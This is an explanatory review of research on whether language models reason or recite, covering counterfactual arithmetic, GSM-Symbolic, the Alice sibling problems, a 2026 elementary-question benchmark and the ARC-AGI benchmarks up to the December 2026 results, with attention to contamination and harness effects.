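Asking the altered question several times helps distinguish unreliability from inability, which a single attempt can't do. A model that answers correctly only sometimes is unreliable, while one that fails every time, even with examples and plenty of space to write out its reasoning, probably lacks the ability.

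### Arithmetic in unusual bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions of 11 tasks. For example, they set two-digit addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 makes 63 because 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over. They also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood each new rule. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step.

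| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a grid | North and south swap | 98% | 71% | 100% |
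| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

In the chess test, half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops but could barely use them to judge whether an opening was legal. On addition problems, it did better in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%) than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%), which are rarer in text. If it had a general method for addition, its accuracy should not depend on how common a base is.

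But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 39% to 88% without retraining. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together. They suspect that people could handle the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this.

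No one appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores describe only earlier models. But researchers still use the method. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version of the GSM8K school maths problems in which each problem has its own definitions of the arithmetic signs. In one problem, for example, a + b might mean the ordinary sum minus 2.

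### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models scored lower on these than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

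A separate test added a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. This lowered scores by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

Later work has weakened both results. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models on the new names and numbers, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. Luck can affect scores on a set of only 100 original problems, where a model with a true success rate of 85% will typically score three or four points too high or too low. The new problems also contained larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues found different weaknesses in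 different models, including poor arithmetic and losing track of which number belonged to which object.

Still, 21 of the original 25 models scored higher on the old problems than they typically did on the new ones, which is hard to explain by chance affecting each model separately. But the models all took the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, nearly every model would score lower on the new problems. Contamination would have the same effect.

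A March 2026 repeat of the irrelevant-sentence test suggests that many of the added sentences were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote additions for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the additions irrelevant. It rejected one about three of a basketball player's shots turning out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change his total. Scores on the full set fell about as much as in 2024, but on the 117 problems with irrelevant additions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, which could be chance. Better models can't fully explain the smaller drop, because GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study. However, because the judge was a language model, it may have favoured sentences that language models find easy to ignore.

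### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much simpler problem: given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They made four versions that differed only in the numbers, none above 7, and ran each at least 30 times per model.

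Most models from 2023 and 2024 were right less than 40% of the time, and several were never right. GPT-4o did best at 59%. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Models did well on control questions about the same families, such as how many girls there were in total, so the numbers were not the difficulty.

In a small transfer experiment in the same paper, Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems made from the original template, and its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed again on a slightly longer problem with both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the original problem was public, showed the same pattern. We would expect this if the problem had leaked into its training data, but it doesn't prove that it did.

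Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, and its accuracy varied widely with the numbers used in the problem. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning solved 73% of the problems in the AIME 2024 maths exam but got the friends problem right 0.3% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% over the friends problem and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied only a little, although contamination could have helped them too. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

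### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark that Kelly and colleagues published on 24 November 2026, has tested current models using both altered questions and repeated attempts. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. In one family, each question comes with a picture of coloured writing. One asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, and another asks for the colour of every vowel.

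Kelly and colleagues built the exam in five steps:

1. They wrote new questions that were simple to explain and needed no expertise, and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts.
2. They wrote four variants of each question, and kept only variants that at least one of seven models got wrong. This left 315 families.
3. Four people tried each original question. Families stayed in only if at least three of the four answered correctly, which left 251.
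4. They checked the questions for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. This left 136.
5. They dropped one variant from each family.

Step 4 removed 115 of 251 families, or 46%. Because of the selection in steps 1 and 2, the exam can't measure how often models fail at ordinary simple questions. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the question writing finished, so nobody wrote the questions to defeat those models in particular. But Kelly and colleagues used answers from the tested models when they checked the questions and chose which variants to drop. They dropped the redundant variant that models got right most often if the checks flagged none in a family, which may have lowered the scores a little.

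Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of answers that were correct. The stricter measure, family pass^4, is the probability that four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, would all be correct. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

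C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This gives 100% for six correct answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

| Model | One attempt at a question | All four attempts at a question | All 16 attempts at a family |
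|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models, shown in the first five rows, average 85.8% on the family measure. Scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 54.2%, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released less than five months later, scored 86.9%.

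### Scattered slips or systematic gaps

The top five models average about 97% on single attempts. The family measure requires 16 correct answers, so if a model's errors were independent, it would score about 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. These models averaged 85.8%, so their errors are probably not random slips.

The 88.5% applies instead to a model that always fails 3% of the questions and never fails the rest. Repeating a question then makes no difference, so only the four questions matter.

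| How a 3% error rate could arise | Expected family score |
|---|---|
| Every attempt at every question has a 3% chance of error | 61% |
| The model always fails 3% of questions, scattered at random over the families | 88.5% |
| The model always fails 3% of questions, and these make up whole families | 97% |
| Actual average of the top five | 85.8% |

The top models' errors are mostly concentrated on particular questions, which are spread over many families. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case, failing all four attempts at about 2% of questions and giving inconsistent results on very few others. GPT-6.2 Sol was less predictable. It failed all four attempts at about 1.6% of questions and got another 2.6% right only some of the time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on the family measure to questions a model missed on all six attempts, and half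 to inconsistency.

A model that lacked a whole skill, such as reading colours, should fail entire families of questions, but this rarely happened. For each of the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Many models often failed the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Either the variant was harder in a way its writers did not notice, or it had a flaw that the checks missed.

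Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. Their finding that nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every family is weak evidence for this, because a model needs only one success in 16 attempts and can get it from the easiest of the four questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 98.8% by this standard while getting almost a third of its answers wrong. The perfect scores on neighbouring questions are much better evidence.

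### What the wrong answers have in common

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so we would expect a large share of visual errors. This percentage also mostly describes weaker models, since the top five gave only about 9% of the wrong answers. But the best models have trouble with pictures too. The top nine scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

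More reasoning helped far more on text tasks than on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Its text errors at low effort were therefore mostly failures to use an ability it had. Its vision errors look more like a real limit in perception. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photo may still reason correctly from the wrong number, so its error is weak evidence about whether its reasoning transfers.

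### How people do on the same kinds of question

People make many mistakes on elementary questions. On the 315 original questions that Kelly and colleagues gave to people, individual people answered correctly 80.3% of the time. One question mentioned an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. They answered a more familiar question instead, as critics accuse models of doing. People show a similar weakness on the Wason selection task.

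People averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions in the final exam, but this overstates their ability because the exam kept only questions that most people had solved. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts, although their scores also include the variants, which people did not take. Nobody measured people on the family standard, which requires all 16 attempts to be correct. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of success on each attempt would meet it about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because someone who has solved a question once tends to solve it again. The exam therefore can't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

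The results show that people and models find different things hard. People did best on vision questions and worst on maths and symbol tasks, while models did the reverse. This explains why model failures look so odd. When people see a model miscount keys on a ring, they assume it will fail at anything harder, because a person who couldn't count keys would fail at harder tasks too.

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, was for some time a popular example of a test on which people beat every model. Its human baseline is 83.7%. The website now has a line through the claim that this beat every model tested, and through the 81.9% scored by Claude Fable, the best model at the time. Even the earlier lead was weak evidence that people did better, because the baseline comes from only nine people. If their scores typically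 differed from the average by 10 points, the average would be uncertain by about 3 points, more than the 1.8-point lead.

### Pattern-matching or unreliable ability

Two readings of these failures are common. On the pattern-matching reading, a model finds a similar problem in its training data and reuses the steps, so it fails when the resemblance misleads it. On the other reading, the model has the ability but doesn't always use it. The two make different predictions about the errors:

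- Pattern-matching should produce errors that lean towards the familiar answer and become more common as the question gets rarer. Training on one version should help little with the next.
- Unreliable ability should produce errors that change from one attempt to another and that more reasoning, examples or a general hint can fix.

Results from older models support the pattern-matching explanation fairly well. GPT-4 did worse in rare number bases, and the retrained Llama solved the Alice problem but not a longer version of it. Newer models still make some of these errors. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, but few of the questions were disguised versions of famous puzzles, so the rate on such questions could be much higher.

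The results of the best models of late 2026 on text questions are better explained by unreliable ability than by memory alone. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the family measure for maths and symbol tasks, some of which require following arbitrary rules, much as Wu and colleagues' tasks did. At low reasoning effort it scored 57%. If the model were only matching each question to one it remembered, it is not obvious why a little more reasoning would help so much.

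Neither interpretation explains the questions that a model gets wrong every time while solving three similar ones. Many of these questions involve pictures, and the most likely cause is that the model didn't perceive the picture correctly. To check this, testers could describe the picture in words and ask the question again. If the model then answers correctly, the fault was in its perception. If it still fails, its reasoning is the more likely cause.

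## The ARC-AGI benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 as a full case

François Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. He wanted tasks that people find easy and that nobody could prepare for. AI systems did badly on each of the three versions at first and much better later, though sceptics had taken the early failures as signs of a lasting gap.

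| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with several rules combined | Play a game without instructions |
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 60% on average | About ten people tried each game, and at least two finished it |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 3% (April 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
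| Later AI score | 55.5% (2024), before reasoning models took over | 91.25% (December 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

### ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of reasoning models

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second only the largest, now red. The solver would then have to keep only the largest shape in the new grid and colour it red.

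Every puzzle has a different rule. The rules rely only on ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Two people who took the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

AI systems improved slowly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded to run the benchmarks, gives the history in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs led for the next three years. Language models grew enormously over the same period, but this did little to raise scores. During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The main advance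 was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in a puzzle before the model answers. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The foundation concluded that ordinary language models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and that reasoning before answering gave them their first real ability to adapt. It added that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, which is good evidence that the reasoning matters. But the 2024 contest entries got past 50% by retraining on each puzzle, so step-by-step reasoning was not the only way to do well.

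A correct grid also doesn't guarantee that a model has fully grasped the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five further tests of each rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all at low reasoning effort, produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the public training puzzles but passed all five tests on only 38% to 58%. Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. GPT-5.4's pass rates on the individual tests ranged from 74% to 85%. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five tests on 34% of the puzzles, compared with the 47% it actually passed.

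### ARC-AGI-2

The second version kept the format but made the puzzles harder. Most combine two or more rules, and the makers removed any that a program could solve by brute force, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. People averaged about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

The makers of ARC-AGI-2 tested its puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, scored about 3% in April 2025, four months after its breakthrough on the first version of the benchmark. Someone could reasonably have concluded that o3's new ability was narrow.

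But the gap closed quickly. The winning entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24.03% at about 20 cents per puzzle. Commercial models were not bound by the contest's cost limit. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% inside a system from the company Poetiq, at about $30 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the Poetiq system has a model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks it and fixes errors. When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called both earlier versions effectively saturated.

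### Training coverage and look-alike puzzles

Chollet and colleagues, who made the benchmarks, were cautious about this success. They argue that reasoning models work reliably only where their training covers the subject well and a program can check the answers. They think human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way.

The claim about models fits the retraining experiment in which reasoning carried over to a new setting only if pre-training had included some material on that setting. The claim about people is too strong, because their success on Wason's selection task depends heavily on what the rule is about.

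The makers also believe that training on similar puzzles made the first two versions easier for AI. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could do this:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style.
2. Have a model solve them.
3. Check the solutions with a program.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

A model that had practised on millions of puzzles would probably have seen something similar to a private test puzzle, even though nobody had leaked it. Public tools for generating such puzzles already exist, including ReARC, which produces new examples of the 400 public training tasks, according to *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026).

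The makers' evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the test prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC-AGI colours for those numbers, so its training data must have included ARC-AGI material.

However, this doesn't show that Google trained Gemini on generated look-alikes. The original puzzles have been public since 2019, so the model could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages. ARC Prize said it couldn't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had raised scores. Even a model that trains on millions of puzzles and then solves a private one with a new rule has transferred something, although only to a task of the same kind.

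### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The makers responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the player has to carry over what it has learned.

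The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects, and made the private games unlike the public ones. To check that two games differed enough, they asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's measure of the distance between tasks, which also depends on how much one task's solution shortens another's.

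Scores depend on how many actions the player takes as well as on whether it wins. For each level a system completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 earns (10/100)², or 1%. The score for a single level can go up to 115%, so that efficient play on one level can make up for slightly wasteful play on another.

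The score for a game is a weighted average of its levels. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and a game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the system finished. The table shows the resulting scores for a system that plays every five-level game the same way.

| What the system does in each game | Levels solved | Score |
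|---|---|---|
| Solves level 1 with four times the human number of actions | 20% | 0.4% |
| Solves level 1 with the human number | 20% | 6.7% |
| Solves all five with ten times the human number | 100% | 1% |
| Solves all five with twice the human number | 100% | 25% |
| Solves the first four with the human number | 80% | 66.7% |
| Solves all five with the human number | 100% | 100% |

A system can solve more than 1% of the levels and still score below 1%. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved the first of eight levels in a game called ar25 and earned 0.15% for the game. Even perfect play on that level would have earned only 2.8%.

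The third row of the table can't occur in official runs, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to save money. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level that took so long would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on an early level doesn't get to attempt the later ones, which count for more.

At launch on 25 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

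### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. This means that about ten members of the public tried each game and at least two of them finished it. It doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. This probably understates what they could do, since they had only one attempt at each game and many gave up early. According to the technical report, the typical unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed.

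A score of 100% is therefore a higher standard than most testers met. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it, so the hardest levels compare AI with the most successful players. The designers also revised or dropped games that people found too hard. These changes make the human results look better, but they don't explain why models scored close to zero. Choosing games that people can finish doesn't by itself make the games harder for AI.

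### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the reasoning that went with them. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the private games and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Three kinds of failure stood out:

- **Noticing an effect without grasping its purpose.** This was the most common failure. In the game cd82, Opus knew within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern.
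- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models took unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.
- **Winning a level without learning from it.** Opus solved the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. This was wrong, but the level was forgiving. Opus then applied the same theory to the second level and never recovered.

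The last two directly concern transfer. Mistaking a new game for Breakout is negative transfer from training, and failing to use lessons from the first level to solve the second is a failure of near transfer.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often hit on the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

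AI agents read these records first and a person checked their findings, so another analyst might sort the errors differently. OpenAI also later found that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, which may have caused some of the errors. A model that has to work out the game again each turn could easily keep reaching different conclusions, as GPT-5.5 did.

### What the harness changed

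Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around existing models, using only three of the public games. It then tried the harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it run code to search the record of its past moves. In another game, bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

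The foundation draws two lessons from this. The first is that Opus could read the grids and enter moves well enough to win, since the harness left the model unchanged. That holds for tr87 at least. The second is that a harness built for games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. But the harness did carry over to tr87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, and bp35 was hard for people too.

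OpenAI raised a different objection in July, after its new model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company writes that the result puzzled it because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. It identified two problems with the official harness. The harness showed the model its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, and it deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

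OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The 13.3% is Sol's score on the public games, so these figures aren't comparable with the 7.8%. With the new settings, Sol also solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

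In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games in advance. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

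Whether a harness is fair depends on what it adds. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This distinction is sensible because a harness made for the benchmark contains some of the harness designers' understanding of the games, while a general memory does not. ARC Prize now reports scores with both its standard harness and one that uses the model developer's memory features.

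### Explaining the jump to GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. With those features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says this surprised it, because it had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

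The model was the same for both of Astra's scores, so memory between turns explains the gap. It also explains why the amount of reasoning had a large effect on one score and little on the other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

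Without the memory features, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, so it probably spent much of its effort working things out again. (It isn't clear why it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little.)

But memory doesn't explain Astra's lead over earlier models, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With memory features, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra always scored at least 96.7% on private ones.

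Training on similar games could explain the lead. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games, and ARC Prize's account of the results doesn't discuss Astra's training data. Twenty-five games had been public since March, and a program can tell when a player has won, so OpenAI could have generated similar games and rewarded the model for winning them. But the private games differ from the public ones by design, so the model would need to have learned a general way of approaching unfamiliar games, not just the rules of particular ones.

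Astra's notes are some evidence that it had such an approach. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and predicting the guards' patrols. A model could have learned these habits by practising on games, writing software or both.

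General progress is the remaining explanation, and the scoring makes it more plausible. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each level it reaches in a five-level game and uses twice as many actions as people do. It will score about 3%. If its chance rises to 90% and it plays as efficiently as people, it will score about 69%. The score is 23 times as high, although the chance of solving each level has less than doubled. Astra's jump may also have been smaller than the comparison with Sol suggests. Six days before Astra's release, the headline of Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026) put another company's model at 30%, though it didn't specify which games or harness.

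Most likely, Astra was better at long interactive tasks in general and the scoring magnified the improvement. Practice on similar games may also have contributed, but how much is unknown. Astra also led on broader indices, but by much less, which would fit either some targeted training or the effect of the scoring.

Even if Astra had practised on similar games, it still had to work out the rules of each private game, and it did so with less trial and error than people. This is efficient learning by Chollet's definition, at least for small grid games. But if Astra had practised, the comparison with people would be less fair, because the testers had never seen this kind of game.

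The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can reason only within the coverage of their training data. The makers designed the games to fall outside that coverage, and a model solved them within six months. A defender of the claim can reply that OpenAI must have extended the coverage, but without evidence about the training data, the same reply could be made to any success. A fairer test would be a new kind of task that developers have had no chance to train for. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks.

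### Good scores from narrow systems

Some systems do fairly well on ARC-AGI puzzles and can do almost nothing else. Chollet and colleagues describe two, CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and no pre-training. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description of the examples. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and improves its answer in up to 16 steps. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got a similar result by training a small model for an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, for $0.000035 per puzzle.

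| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | not given | 13% |
| o3 (medium), April 2025 | not given | 3% |

These systems took different sets of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little. But all four scored at least as high on ARC-AGI-2 as o3, which could also write essays, translate and program. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a system is more general.

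This doesn't make the puzzles worthless. CompressARC learns each rule from a handful of examples with very little built-in knowledge, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It does so only for coloured grids, however, which is a very narrow scope. (Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to recover equations from scientific data, so its method is somewhat broader than its score suggests.)

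A narrow approach also did comparatively well on the early games of ARC-AGI-3. In a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen won with 12.58% on three hidden games. It relied mostly on informed trial and error, yet it scored 25 times as high as the best language model at the full launch in March 2026. The two scores come from different games, however, and the final games were checked more strictly to prevent lucky wins.

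The contest systems of 2026 fall between narrow solvers and general models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a general language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on contest hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses with short bursts of moves and record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games and credits the result to many design choices. By Chollet's standard, some of the credit belongs to the designer, who knew what kind of task was coming.

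*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) distinguishes training for one benchmark from general post-training. A high score is much better evidence of generality after general post-training than after training for that benchmark. Outsiders can check how open contest entries were trained, but they usually can't check this for commercial models.

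### The results of December 2026 and ARC-AGI-4

The foundation released the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that this was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above any small system from the year before.

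Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that version remains unclaimed. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one of three leading commercial models to beat Tufa Labs' score when run with the standard harness, but the other two beat it easily with their developers' memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
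| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Models saturate ARC-AGI-3 when they have memory features, but not with the standard harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve it with the standard harness too. The remaining gap is due more to poor note-taking than to an inability to work out unfamiliar games, since the same models do that almost perfectly once they can remember their reasoning.

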